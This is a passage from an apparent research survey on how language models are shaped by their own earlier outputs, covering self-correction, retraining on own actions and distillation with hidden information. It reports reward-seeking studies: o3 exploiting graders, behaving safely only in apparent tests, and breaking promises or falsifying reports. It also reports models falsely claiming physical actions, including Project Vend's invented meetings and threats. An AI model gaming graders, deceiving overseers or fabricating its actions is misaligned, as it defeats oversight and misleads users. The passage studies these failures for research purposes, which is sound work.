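Neither experiment shows whether it matters who made the mistake. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. For example, either the Assistant or the user says that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model continues from there. Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − P(correct answer | error in the model's reply) / P(correct answer | error in the user's message)

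A model that recovered from 80% of errors in users' messages but only 28% of the same errors in its own replies would have a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without a thinking mode was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often could have corrected the error but didn't.

Tsui traces this to the demonstrations. In the usual collections of assistant dialogues, the typical reply contains no "wait", "but" or similar sign of a change of course. The cloned Mario also had no examples of recovery to learn from. In two of the three collections of reasoning models' output, the typical reply contains 30 or more of these signs, and reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections cut its blind spot by 76%.

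The 64.5% figure applies to planted errors. When Tsui took mistakes that models had actually made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch many of the others.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026), named for a model's tendency to settle on answers already in the conversation, found much less difference between speakers. In spatial mathematics, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 37% of accuracy on average after wrong answers in the Assistant's earlier turns, and 39% after a wrong suggestion by the user. In coding, the losses were 36% and 45%. On controversial claims, the models switched sides in 28% of replies when the opposite view was presented as their own, in 18% when it was presented as the user's, and in less than 5% when it was absent.

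The timing of the reply may explain why the two studies differ. In Tsui's test, a model has to fix its own error in the middle of a reply, but it responds to a user's error in a new reply. In the tests by Nam and colleagues, the model always responds in a new reply, whoever made the error. Tsui acknowledges that the test can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

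Repetition made pigeonholing worse. In three small open models, average accuracy fell by between 10% and 42% after one planted mistake and by between 24% and 62% after five. Reinforcement learning on conversations with planted mistakes made small models much more accurate after such mistakes than the same training on conversations without planted mistakes. It did not reliably help the models correct their own answers over several turns.

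### A first Yes or No

Earlier answers affect later ones even when nobody has made a mistake. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, wrote six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 subjects, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. He put either "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn as the answer to one question and measured the answer to another:

shift = log-odds of Yes after a first "Yes" − log-odds of Yes after a first "No"

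The two conversations differ by one token. That token changed the probability of Yes by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of 22 open models, and by 71 points in the other, the smallest Qwen3 model. Armstrong calls this effect self-commitment.

Some of the shift is reasonable, because most of the tests told the model to answer as a randomly chosen adult in a survey, and a person's first answer is evidence about their other opinions. The direction of the shift is harder to justify. In the base version of Mistral 7B, a first Yes made a second Yes more likely for 93% of question pairs, compared with 48% after instruction tuning. In one Qwen3 model, that share rose from 12% to 81% when the opening instructions described a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent. The logical relations between the questions stayed the same, so much of the shift must come from how each model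 responds to its earlier answer in a given role.

### Repairs in the middle of an answer

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) studied what happens when an error appears partway through a chain of reasoning. They took correct solutions by Gemma 2 9B, altered one step, cut off everything after it and let the model continue. An AI judge classified 21,238 continuations.

| Questions | Accuracy before any change | Ignored the error, right answer | Corrected the error openly | Wrong answer |
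|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The figures for open correction are too high. Two people who labelled a sample of 500 often found that the model had ignored the error. They always agreed on whether the error had led to a wrong answer.

The difficulty of the question mattered more than the kind of error. Altered numbers led to wrong answers in 3.9% of cases in school mathematics and 64.5% in a harder arithmetic test. On easy questions, the model seemed able to reach the answer without the altered step. It could not do this in Tsui's easiest tests, because the planted error was the final answer.

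### Three explanations and a test

Sinha and colleagues suspect that self-conditioning comes from prediction itself. A model trained to continue text would predict more errors after a record full of them, because such a record probably comes from an error-prone speaker. Suppose 95% of speakers in the training data get 1% of their turns wrong, and the other 5%, the careless speakers, get 30% wrong. An unknown speaker's first turn has a 2.5% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, there is a 61% chance that the speaker is careless and a 19% chance that the next turn is wrong too. After two wrong turns, the chance of a third is 29%.

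This is a good way to predict a recorded speaker but a bad way to act, because errors that an experimenter planted are not evidence of how well the model can read a dictionary. This explanation fits the finding by Amit and colleagues that the whole answer matters more than its latest part, but not the finding by Nam and colleagues that a user's mistakes do about as much harm as the Assistant's.

Another possibility is that the context is unfamiliar to the model. Demonstrations rarely contain wrong replies, so the model has had little practice continuing after one, as with exposure bias. The irrelevant text that broke Serval's numbering supports this explanation because it contained no errors.

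Under self-delusion, the model would instead treat its earlier reply as coming from someone who knew the answer, so it would repeat the same mistake rather than make new ones. In a multiple-choice science test by Nam and colleagues, 45% of the wrong answers from a small Gemma 2 model repeated the planted mistake after two earlier turns, and 98% did so after ten. But simple copying would produce the same pattern. Self-delusion also can't explain much of the running sum, because it requires a fact hidden from the model, and the model can see the whole dictionary.

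A modified running sum could separate the three. The model would reply with each word's number instead of a total, so no mistake would carry over to the next turn. The experimenter would then compare three edited histories with a normal one.

| Edited history | If unfamiliar context is the cause | If the model infers an error-prone speaker | If it is self-delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct numbers in a strange format | More errors | No change | No change |
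| Many wrong numbers, for words that don't come up again | More errors | More errors | No change |
| One wrong number, for the word now asked about | Follows the user's hint | Follows the user's hint | Repeats the wrong number |

For the last history, the experimenter would cover that word's dictionary entry and have the user give a hint that is usually right. To rule out copying, the experimenter could add a note that the earlier number was a random guess. A model that merely copies would still repeat the number, but one that had relied on the speaker's knowledge should stop repeating it.

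### Words placed in the model's mouth

A model could avoid self-delusion if it could tell which words it had chosen. The text of a conversation doesn't contain this information, but the network's internal activity might. In 2025, Anthropic tested this on its Claude models. Researchers showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind and forced an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its reply. When they then asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually answered that it was an accident.

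A model could give that answer just by noticing that the word didn't fit. So the experimenters added the activity pattern for the forced word to the network before the word appeared. Claude Opus 4.1 then called the word an accident less often, and sometimes invented a reason for having chosen it. Adding the pattern after the word did not have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on what the network had computed before the word appeared.

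The ability is unreliable. In a related test, experimenters planted a concept in the network's activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Opus 4.1 identified the concept in only about 20% of trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a later study of this kind of detection, found that it comes from post-training, not pretraining. Some changes to the network's internal activity raised the detection rate considerably, so models may be able to detect more than they usually report.

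Recognising an unrelated word is also easier than what the fast-food chatbot would need to do. Its guess of "cheeseburgers" would match its earlier activity, because it chose the word itself. To avoid self-delusion, it would have to treat that match as a sign that the word was only a guess, and give more weight to the customer's correction. Anthropic's experiments tested what models report about their words when asked, not how much they rely on those words afterwards.

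## The padlock and the three cards: retraining a model on its own actions

In a simple card game, a player puts down a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A heart in the first round wins half the time, whatever the player does next, and every other sequence loses. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) uses this game to show that a perfect predictor can play badly even when it has full information about the game.

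### A good opening that most players waste

The recorded players choose every card at random. Only a quarter of those who open with a diamond go on to play two more, so a diamond opening wins 25% of the time and a heart opening 50%. Each recording starts with the result. To make the model play well, the program writes "win" at the top of a new record and lets the model fill in the moves of a winner. For the first card, the model gives

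P(diamond | win) = (1/2 · 1/4) / (1/2 · 1/4 + 1/2 · 1/2) = 1/3

This prediction is accurate, since two thirds of the recorded winners opened with a heart, but it is a poor way to play. After a first diamond, the model always plays two more, because every recorded winner who opened with a diamond did the same, so it wins every game it opens with a diamond. But it opens two thirds of its games with a heart and wins only half of those, so it wins 67% of games when it could win them all. The recordings marked as wins include only the heart openings that succeeded, and writing "win" at the top of a live game doesn't make a heart opening more likely to succeed.

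Douglas and colleagues call this fault predictor-policy incoherence. The model chooses its actions as if a less able agent would make the later moves. As in self-delusion, it treats its own action as evidence, but here the evidence is about who is playing. A player who opens with a diamond usually wastes it. More recordings of the same players would not fix this, but recordings of players who always followed through on their opening would, because a diamond opening would then win every time.

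The fault gets worse as plans get longer. If winning took ten diamonds instead of three, the model would open with a diamond in only 1 game in 257.

### Retraining on the model's own wins

The remedy is to let the model play, keep the games it wins, retrain it on those and repeat. Let p be the probability that it opens with a diamond. The model already plays the later diamonds correctly, so a diamond opening now wins every time and a heart opening still wins half the time. Among its wins, the share that began with a diamond is

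new p = p / (p + (1 − p) · 1/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

| Player | Opens with a diamond | Games won | Incoherence at the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 37.5% | 0.057 |
| Model told to win | 1/3 | 66.7% | 0.059 |
| After 1 retraining | 1/2 | 75.0% | 0.057 |
| After 2 | 2/3 | 83.3% | 0.044 |
| After 3 | 4/5 | 90.0% | 0.028 |
| After 4 | 8/9 | 94.4% | 0.016 |

Each retraining doubles the odds of a diamond opening, because that opening is twice as likely to win. In the ten-diamond game, the odds start at 1 to 256, so the model needs eight retrainings to reach even odds.

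The last column compares how a player opens across all its games with how it opens in the games it wins. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Douglas and colleagues define a policy's incoherence as the sum of these divergences over all situations. Incoherence is zero when a policy already acts the way it does in its own wins.

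They prove that repeated retraining leads to a policy that no other policy can beat, on these conditions:

- The game has a fixed starting point and a finite number of steps, situations and actions.
- The player can see the current situation in full.
- The only reward is a win or a loss at the end, and it depends on the final situation and action.
- The first policy has full support, meaning that it gives every action some probability in every situation.

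The proof works backwards from the last move. At that move, each retraining multiplies the odds between two actions by the ratio of their chances of winning, so the probability of the worse action shrinks toward zero. Once the last moves have settled, the same argument applies to the move before. Actions that are equally good keep their original proportions.

Full support is easy to lose. If the program always plays the model's most likely card, it opens every game with a heart, so no win begins with a diamond, and retraining can never bring the diamond back. A very small probability can have the same effect in practice. If winning took 20 diamonds, the model would open with a diamond about once in 262,000 games, and a set of 10,000 games would probably contain no such opening.

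### Fifteen switches

Retraining a model on its own actions also works on self-delusion. In the two-box game, a model retrained on its own games learns the true odds. Unlike counterfactual teaching, this method needs no expert, but it does need a world that responds to the model's actions and a hidden fact that is set independently of them.

Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock, which opens when its 15 switches match a secret code. Ten positions in the code stay the same in every game and five change at random. The switches start in a random arrangement, and the player flips one per turn. The recorded experts know the whole code and need at most 15 flips. The model learns from records that show the starting arrangement, the flips and the lock opening, but not the code. In these records, the lock always opens once the expert has set the five switches the model can't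 know, so the model comes to expect the lock to open after its own guesses too.

The researchers trained a small transformer on the experts' games. They then let it play, labelled games as failures if the lock stayed shut, and trained it on the results. For comparison, they trained another model only on random flips.

| Model | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the experts' games | 1.386 | 16.3% |
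| Then retrained on its own games | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random flips | not given | 0.05% |

The delusion measure is the KL divergence between the probability the model assigns to the lock opening and the true probability. A model that was certain of an outcome would score 1.386 if the outcome's true probability were 25%, and about 0.177 if it were 84%.

Retraining corrected most of the model's false confidence but barely changed how often it succeeded, because retraining couldn't reveal the code. Five unknown switches have 32 possible settings. A player who flips each switch once passes through six of them, which gives at most a 19% chance of opening the lock. A model with less false confidence could do better by trying more combinations, but the retrained model gained less than one percentage point here. The experts' games were still valuable because they taught the model the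 ten fixed positions. The model trained only on random flips hardly ever succeeded.

In a smaller version with six switches, the loss settled higher during retraining than it had on the experts' games. This was expected, because a player who is guessing is harder to predict than one who knows the code.

### Tic-tac-toe

The researchers studied predictor-policy incoherence using tic-tac-toe. They trained a small model on all 255,168 possible games, most of which contain many bad moves. They then told it to win, had it play 10,000 games against a random opponent, and retrained it on those games. They did this twice and repeated the whole experiment four times. A win scores 1 and a draw 0.5.

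| Model told to win | Score going first | Score going second | Incoherence going first | Incoherence going second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.713 | 0.615 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After 1 retraining | 0.823 | 0.678 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After 2 | 0.833 | 0.683 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The model's play improved, mostly in the first round. It always went first in the games used for retraining, but its score also rose when it went second. Incoherence fell and then rose, and for the player going first it ended higher than it began.

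This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a decline only in the long run. Even in the exact calculation for the card game, incoherence at the opening rises slightly before it falls. But two rounds of tic-tac-toe can't show whether incoherence would eventually decline. The experiment is good evidence that retraining a model on its own games improves its play, but weaker evidence that the improvement comes from removing incoherence.

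### From small games to chat models

In on-policy training, a model learns from situations that its own actions produced. The reinforcement learning that developers use for chat models is on-policy, since a grader scores the model's own replies. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason reinforcement learning makes models more capable, though they tested only small games. They also suggest that incoherence could help explain why base models need such careful prompting.

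Suppose a model learns from students' exam answers. Students who begin an exact calculation finish it correctly a quarter of the time, and students who estimate get the mark half the time. If the model predicted how successful students begin, it would start two thirds of its answers with an estimate, even if it could complete every calculation. Training it on its own marked answers would correct this, as it does in the card game.

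This example is invented, but there is some evidence that language models benefit from working on their own answers. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that fine-tuning on demonstrations also gives a model an implicit score for every token, which they use as a reward. The score is

log P(token | fully trained model) − log P(token | half-trained copy)

In one example, they changed a correct multiplication by 1.2 in a wage calculation to 2.2, and the wrong digit received a low score. They then had the model answer the same prompts it had been fine-tuned on, and used reinforcement learning to favour its high-scoring tokens. With four base models, this did better on instruction-following tests than fine-tuning alone, even though it used no new demonstrations or human ratings. Some of the gain may come from training for longer.

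Much of the recent debate is about forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns something new. *TMS* (2026) cites several studies in which reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than imitation and generalised better. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a possible reason. Imitation copies the demonstrators' style as well as their answers. In a simple mathematical model, learning that style can disrupt answers that were previously correct, even when every demonstration is right. Reinforcement learning avoids this in the same mathematical model if training starts with no preference between styles.

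*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) keeps ordinary fine-tuning but changes the data. The latest version of the model answers some old prompts, and the answers that score well go into the next round of training. The paper attributes the benefit to training on the model's own answers, not just to their quality. But replaying low-scoring answers was always worse than replaying the original examples, so the filter also seems to matter.

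In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that much of the reported forgetting comes from poorly chosen training settings. They compared plain fine-tuning with self-distillation, an on-policy method that resembles DAgger. In self-distillation, the model writes its own answer, and a copy of the model, given the demonstration, supplies the target probabilities for each token.

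One test compared two settings for plain fine-tuning of a Qwen model to use software tools. The setting that made smaller adjustments scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on older abilities. In a second test, on general-knowledge questions, plain fine-tuning with a well-chosen setting matched reinforcement learning on the new task with almost no forgetting. Self-distillation was less sensitive to the settings, but it could also cause heavy forgetting if researchers chose them only by performance on the new task.

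This weakens the case for on-policy training as a cure for forgetting. It matters less for the padlock or the cards, because the new tasks were mostly multiple-choice questions and tool selection. A gentler setting can't remove self-delusion or incoherence, since both come from predicting the recordings correctly.

### A policy that follows the score

After enough retraining, the card player no longer resembles the players in the recordings. It plays three diamonds because the scorer counts them as a win. If the scorer missed six in ten of those wins, the same procedure would produce a player that always opens with a heart. On-policy training corrects the model's mistakes about its own actions, but the policy now depends on the scoring rather than the script.

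*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled tests in which language models learned to exploit their scoring. For example, they overstated their confidence in an answer or behaved safely only in situations that looked like tests. In some cases, the exploits became more common while the ordinary performance score stayed the same or improved.

A model could learn a separate shortcut for each weakness in its training. It could also learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second habit reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking, which means using a particular trick to score well, such as skipping a program's difficult tests. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of text describes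 a grader that rewards even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 reasons about the grader and answers 4.

Ordinary tests can't detect the habit while the grader rewards what the developers want, because a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model then do the same thing. Adding more training tasks doesn't solve this either, as long as the grader is right about them. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about the grader:

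1. They wrote a description of a fictional world in which the grader rewards one coding style and another authority wants the opposite. For example, the grader prefers single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The other authority could also be the users or a fictional EU law.
2. A language model expanded this into thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents describe what each side wants, but never how an AI behaves, so there is no conduct to copy.
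3. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies did the same programming tasks.

The measure is

grader gap = share using the style when the grader wants it − share using it when the other authority wants it

If the first copy used single quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap, and a model that ignored both would have a gap of zero.

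The researchers put the beliefs into training documents because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. They needed a second authority because a model that knew only the grader's taste might assume that users shared it and adopt the style to please them.

### More training, more attention to the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* applied the test to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The full paper reports averages over 14 sets of coding tasks. Later versions sided with the grader more strongly against each of the other three authorities. When two of those three conflicted, the gap changed little, so learning to obey any authority in the documents would not explain the trend.

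Another experiment was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. The figures measure how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

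In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and much less honest otherwise. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method always correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, possibly because the original model already did. The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. Its average gap on one style was 86 points, compared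 with 33 for the original. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap increased less, from 2 points in the original to 15 in a cheating version.

These results come from short tasks. The evidence of an increase comes from a single training run, and the increase was weaker or uncertain in two of the main sets of coding tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Højmark and colleagues had warned that such a result is hard to interpret, because they had to adjust their own documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. The trend may be specific to o3 or to how OpenAI trained it.

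There is a theoretical reason to expect it more widely. Suppose training covers ten kinds of task. A trick that works in only one of them raises success there from 50% to 60%, and average success across all ten to 51%. Working out what the grader wants raises success from 50% to 55% in all ten. If each habit applies across all of training, then by the arithmetic of the card game, one retraining multiplies the odds of the trick by 1.02 and the odds of the general habit by 1.10. *Physics of RL* develops this idea in a toy model, in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

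Developers can also reward good conduct in training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues made training that rewarded beneficial behaviour a small part of a broader mix. According to OpenAI, the model became more truthful, more open to correction and harder to steer towards harm. It also improved on dozens of evaluations, including some with subjects and grading methods that were not part of that training.

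These results show that the effects of scoring good conduct can spread well beyond the training tasks. They don't rule out reward-seeking, because a model that expected graders to reward truthfulness would also do well on such evaluations. The contrastive test could help separate the two explanations. Researchers would train one copy of the model to believe that graders reward truthfulness and another to believe that they penalise it, then check whether both still told the truth.

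## The claimed laptop: copying a speaker who knew or did more than the model can

Some false statements by chat models describe things that no language model could have done. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed that it had run code on its own MacBook Pro. Marks and colleagues recount that Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) documented these claims, along with o3's stories about using the laptop. In one story, o3 said it had miscopied a number by hand because the screen split the number across lines.

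Another case comes from Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It was told that it was "a digital agent" and that people at Andon Labs, an AI safety company, could do physical work for it. On 31 March 2025, the model described a conversation with Sarah from Andon Labs about restocking, but Sarah did not exist. After an employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it wrote that it had signed the contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it promised to deliver products to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

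Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and the model tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then wrote notes about a meeting at which security had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. That meeting never happened either, but afterwards the model stopped claiming to be a person.

### Playing a person or pleasing a grader

The records show what the two models wrote but not why. Marks and colleagues attribute both cases to the characters a model learns from its training text, many of whom are human. If the Assistant is partly built from such characters, the model will sometimes write the Assistant's part as if the Assistant were human. In a milder example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar.

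This explanation works best for claims that gain the model nothing. Suppose a model says it spent a weekend reading a document the user sent a minute ago. No user would believe this or be more satisfied by it, but a person with the same task might say it truthfully.

Training could also reward other false claims. If a grader sees only the final answer and can't check whether any code ran, it may score "I ran this and got 17" higher than "I estimated 17". Reinforcement learning would then make the false claim more common, whether or not the model was playing a human.

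A model may also know that its claim is false. Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, tasks it couldn't do, such as carrying out an algorithm exactly as written and reporting the result. They found that its written reasoning frequently revealed intentional deception. They argue that this could result from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training a model to reason about written policies before it answers, but they also suggest other explanations. Their evidence concerns o3-mini, so it doesn't settle what happened with o3 and the MacBook.

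These explanations predict different patterns. If the model is continuing a human's part, its false claims should be things a person in its position could truthfully say, including pointless ones. If grading is the cause, the claims should mostly make its answers look better, and they should become rarer when graders check the logs. Both causes could affect the same model.

Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode in the shop or how the model recovered. Parts of the setup were misleading, since the instructions mentioned email but the model was using the chat program Slack. The instructions also called it the owner of a vending machine and gave it a "home office", details that would suit a human shopkeeper. The model's first false claims may have made the later ones more likely, as in self-conditioning.

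### What the transcript leaves out

Human speech can mislead a model even if the model never mistakes itself for a person. Suppose a visitor to a four-floor library asks a clerk where to find a book. The clerk looks it up on a screen that the transcript doesn't record, and replies, "I've just checked, and it's on floor 3." Every recorded clerk checks first and gives the right floor, and each floor is the answer equally often.

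A model trained on these transcripts has no access to the catalogue. The table compares the clerk with the best possible predictor.

| Part of the reply | Recorded clerk | Best predictor | Predictor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I've just checked, and it's on floor" | Always says it, and it is true | Always says it, and it is false | 0 |
| The floor number | Right every time | Right 25% of the time | 1.39 |

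The opening words are the same in every transcript, so the model learns them completely. The floor number depends on the catalogue, so the best the model can do is give each floor a probability of 1/4, for a loss of −log(1/4) = 1.39. More transcripts won't lower this loss.

The model's probabilities are accurate, because it has a one in four chance of naming the right floor. But the visitor sees only one number, after words that express certainty.

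Training also penalises a more honest reply. Suppose another model outputs "I can't see the catalogue from here" half the time and otherwise imitates the clerk. It gives the clerk's opening words a probability of 0.5, which adds 0.69 to its loss on every recorded reply. A developer who chose between the two models by held-out loss would pick the one that always outputs the clerk's claim to have checked.

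Self-delusion isn't to blame here, since the model's very first reply is already unreliable.

### Admitting ignorance at the demonstrator's rate

Demonstrations by people who admit what they don't know help only partly. Suppose a demonstrator gets 100 questions, each with four possible answers. The demonstrator knows 90 of the answers, states them firmly, and says "I don't know" to the other 10 questions. The model knows 60 of those 90 answers and none of the other 10.

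If the model can't tell which of the remaining 40 questions the demonstrator could answer, it copies the mix it saw. It says "I don't know" to about 10 of them and gives firm guesses on the other 30, getting 7 or 8 right. About 75% of its 90 firm answers in total are correct, compared with all of the demonstrator's.

The model admits ignorance exactly as often as the demonstrator did, so counting its admissions wouldn't reveal the problem. For the model to learn to answer the 60 questions and say "I don't know" to the other 40, the demonstrator would have to know exactly what the model knows.

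### The average over what the student cannot see

Researchers call information privileged if it is available during training but not when the model is used, such as the clerk's catalogue. Much of the recent work on privileged information concerns distillation, in which a student model learns to match the token probabilities of a teacher model. In self-distillation, the student and teacher are the same model, but only the teacher receives the privileged information.

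*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) distinguishes a teacher that is a stronger model reading the same input as the student from one that reads something the student never receives. A student might catch up with a stronger teacher if it had more training or a larger network, but it still would not know what is in a catalogue hidden from it.

Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove what the best student does in that case. Let z be what the student sees, r what only the teacher sees, and q(a | z, r) the teacher's probability for the next token a. The student's expected loss is lowest when

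p(a | z) = average over r of q(a | z, r)

where each possible r counts in proportion to its probability given z. The loss that remains is

I(A; R | Z = z)

This is the mutual information between the teacher's token and the hidden information, a measure of how much each reveals about the other. In the library example, r is the catalogue entry. The teacher gives the correct floor a probability of 1, and the average over all entries gives each floor 1/4, so the remaining loss is log 4 = 1.39. Behaviour cloning leads to the same average, because predicting clerks' recorded choices also means averaging over the entries they saw.

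The remaining loss is zero if r is the same for every input, because there is then nothing to average over. It is also zero if the student can work out r from z.

On-policy training doesn't remove the average. Self-distillation trains the student on its own attempts, which discourages self-delusion, but the student still has to name a floor without seeing the catalogue.

### Failed attempts at mathematics

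Hossain and colleagues measured how much a teacher gains from seeing the solution. They took attempts at mathematics problems by two small Qwen3 models (1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters), cut each attempt off at points between 10% and 90% of its length, and let the model continue with different kinds of help. The table shows how often the model reached the right answer.

| What the model saw besides the problem and its attempt | 1.7B, failed attempts | 1.7B, successful attempts | 4B, failed attempts | 4B, successful attempts |
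|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worked solution | 77% | 99% | 67% | 99% |
| The final answer only | 61% | 98% | 59% | 98% |
| A solution to an unrelated problem | 32% | 91% | 37% | 93% |
| Nothing, like the student | 37% | 95% | 50% | 97% |

Most of the teacher's advantage came on attempts that had originally failed. About 70% of the attempts at both model sizes never reached a correct answer, so failed attempts also made up most of the training. The smaller model's score with the final answer alone shows that some of the advantage came from knowing what answer the argument had to reach.

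In mathematics, the answer follows from the problem, so a sufficiently able student could find it without help. This may be why the teacher's advantage on failed attempts fell from 40 percentage points in the smaller model to 17 in the larger one. In the library example, a larger model would be no better at guessing the floor.

Ordinary self-distillation also helped larger models less. Average scores on three sets of competition problems rose by 3.05 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 1.98 at 4 billion and only 0.14 at 8 billion. Hossain and colleagues then trained only on attempts that had reached the right answer. Instead of a worked solution, they showed the teacher another of the student's attempts, usually one that had not. This raised scores by 3.2 to 3.8 points at all three sizes but required generating more attempts.

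The improvement does not prove that hidden knowledge was the main fault in the original method. At 1.7 billion parameters, 62% of the original training attempts hit the length limit before reaching an answer. The new method kept the shortest correct attempt for each problem, so it also gave the student many more examples that reached an answer within the limit.

In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested training on failures more directly. When they restricted distillation to competition problems that the student currently failed, accuracy fell in all eight configurations. The student usually kept matching the teacher more closely as its accuracy fell, so training would have looked like steady progress from the loss alone. The same procedure raised accuracy by 4.6 points when the training problems weren't concentrated on failures. These results support the concern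 about failed attempts, but they don't isolate the effect of what the teacher could see.

### A reference solution that nobody supplied

A student model can also copy the way its teacher refers to hidden information. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example of a distilled model that appealed to a "reference solution" while solving a problem. The teacher had received such a solution during training, but the student's prompt contained none. This is similar to the clerk's "I've just checked". Here the teacher was a version of the same model, so a model can learn to write as if it has a resource it lacks without imitating a human.

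Zhang's remedy uses two teachers, one that sees the whole solution and one that sees only the first half. The student's target is

log q = log q(half) + λ · [log q(whole) − log q(half)] − C

where C makes the probabilities add up to 1. With λ = 0 the student copies the teacher that saw half the solution, and with λ = 1 it copies the teacher that saw all of it. Values in between pass on some of the second half's guidance without making the fully informed teacher the target.

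This method produced 21.7% fewer unsupported shortcuts than copying the fully informed teacher, so most of them remained, and it raised average scores by 2.3 points. The fully informed teacher didn't always make good use of the solution it could see. In a separate test with four tries per problem, its success rate was 90% when the solution was shorter than 128 tokens but 9% when it was between 768 and 1,024 tokens, though problems with longer solutions are probably harder too.

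### Rules that hold for every conversation

The formula for the remaining loss suggests which kinds of hidden information a student can absorb. According to *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026), *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* (Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds. Self-distillation worked when the teacher's extra information was a rule shared by all inputs, such as a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model), but failed when it was specific to one input, such as the answer to one problem. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) also reports the explanation that students fail in mathematics because they learn an average of differently informed teachers.

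Askell and colleagues had already used the favourable case in 2021. They built the early assistant that relied on fourteen sample conversations, then used context distillation, which trains a model to answer without a prompt as it would have answered with that prompt. The conversations were the same for every request, so r had only one value and the student could in principle match the teacher exactly.

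The teacher and the student were also the same model, so the teacher had no knowledge that the student lacked. A teacher prompted to admit ignorance would therefore do so where the student was ignorant too. A human expert's admissions would instead reflect what the expert didn't know.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used a related method to teach ethical conduct. They gave a model extra instructions, such as to be honest and open, when it wrote the training replies, then removed those instructions before training. Training on these replies reduced misconduct in their blackmail and sabotage tests more than training on good replies written without the instructions.

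A role consists largely of rules that apply to every conversation, but much of what its holder knows applies only to a single case. Developers can use demonstrations to teach the model a rule such as "Check the catalogue before naming a floor" and let it look up a fact such as "the book is on floor 3", provided that it has a catalogue to check. The transcripts should then show the search, as with the restaurant menu.

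In the shop's first phase, the model often promised low prices and short delivery times without looking them up. The developers took a similar approach to fixing this in the next phase. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), they told the model to check both with its research tools before replying. The prices and delivery times it quoted went up but became more realistic, and Anthropic counts this instruction among the most effective changes. The shop also had newer models and better tools by then, so the instruction was not the only reason it became more successful.

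### When a student can recover the fact

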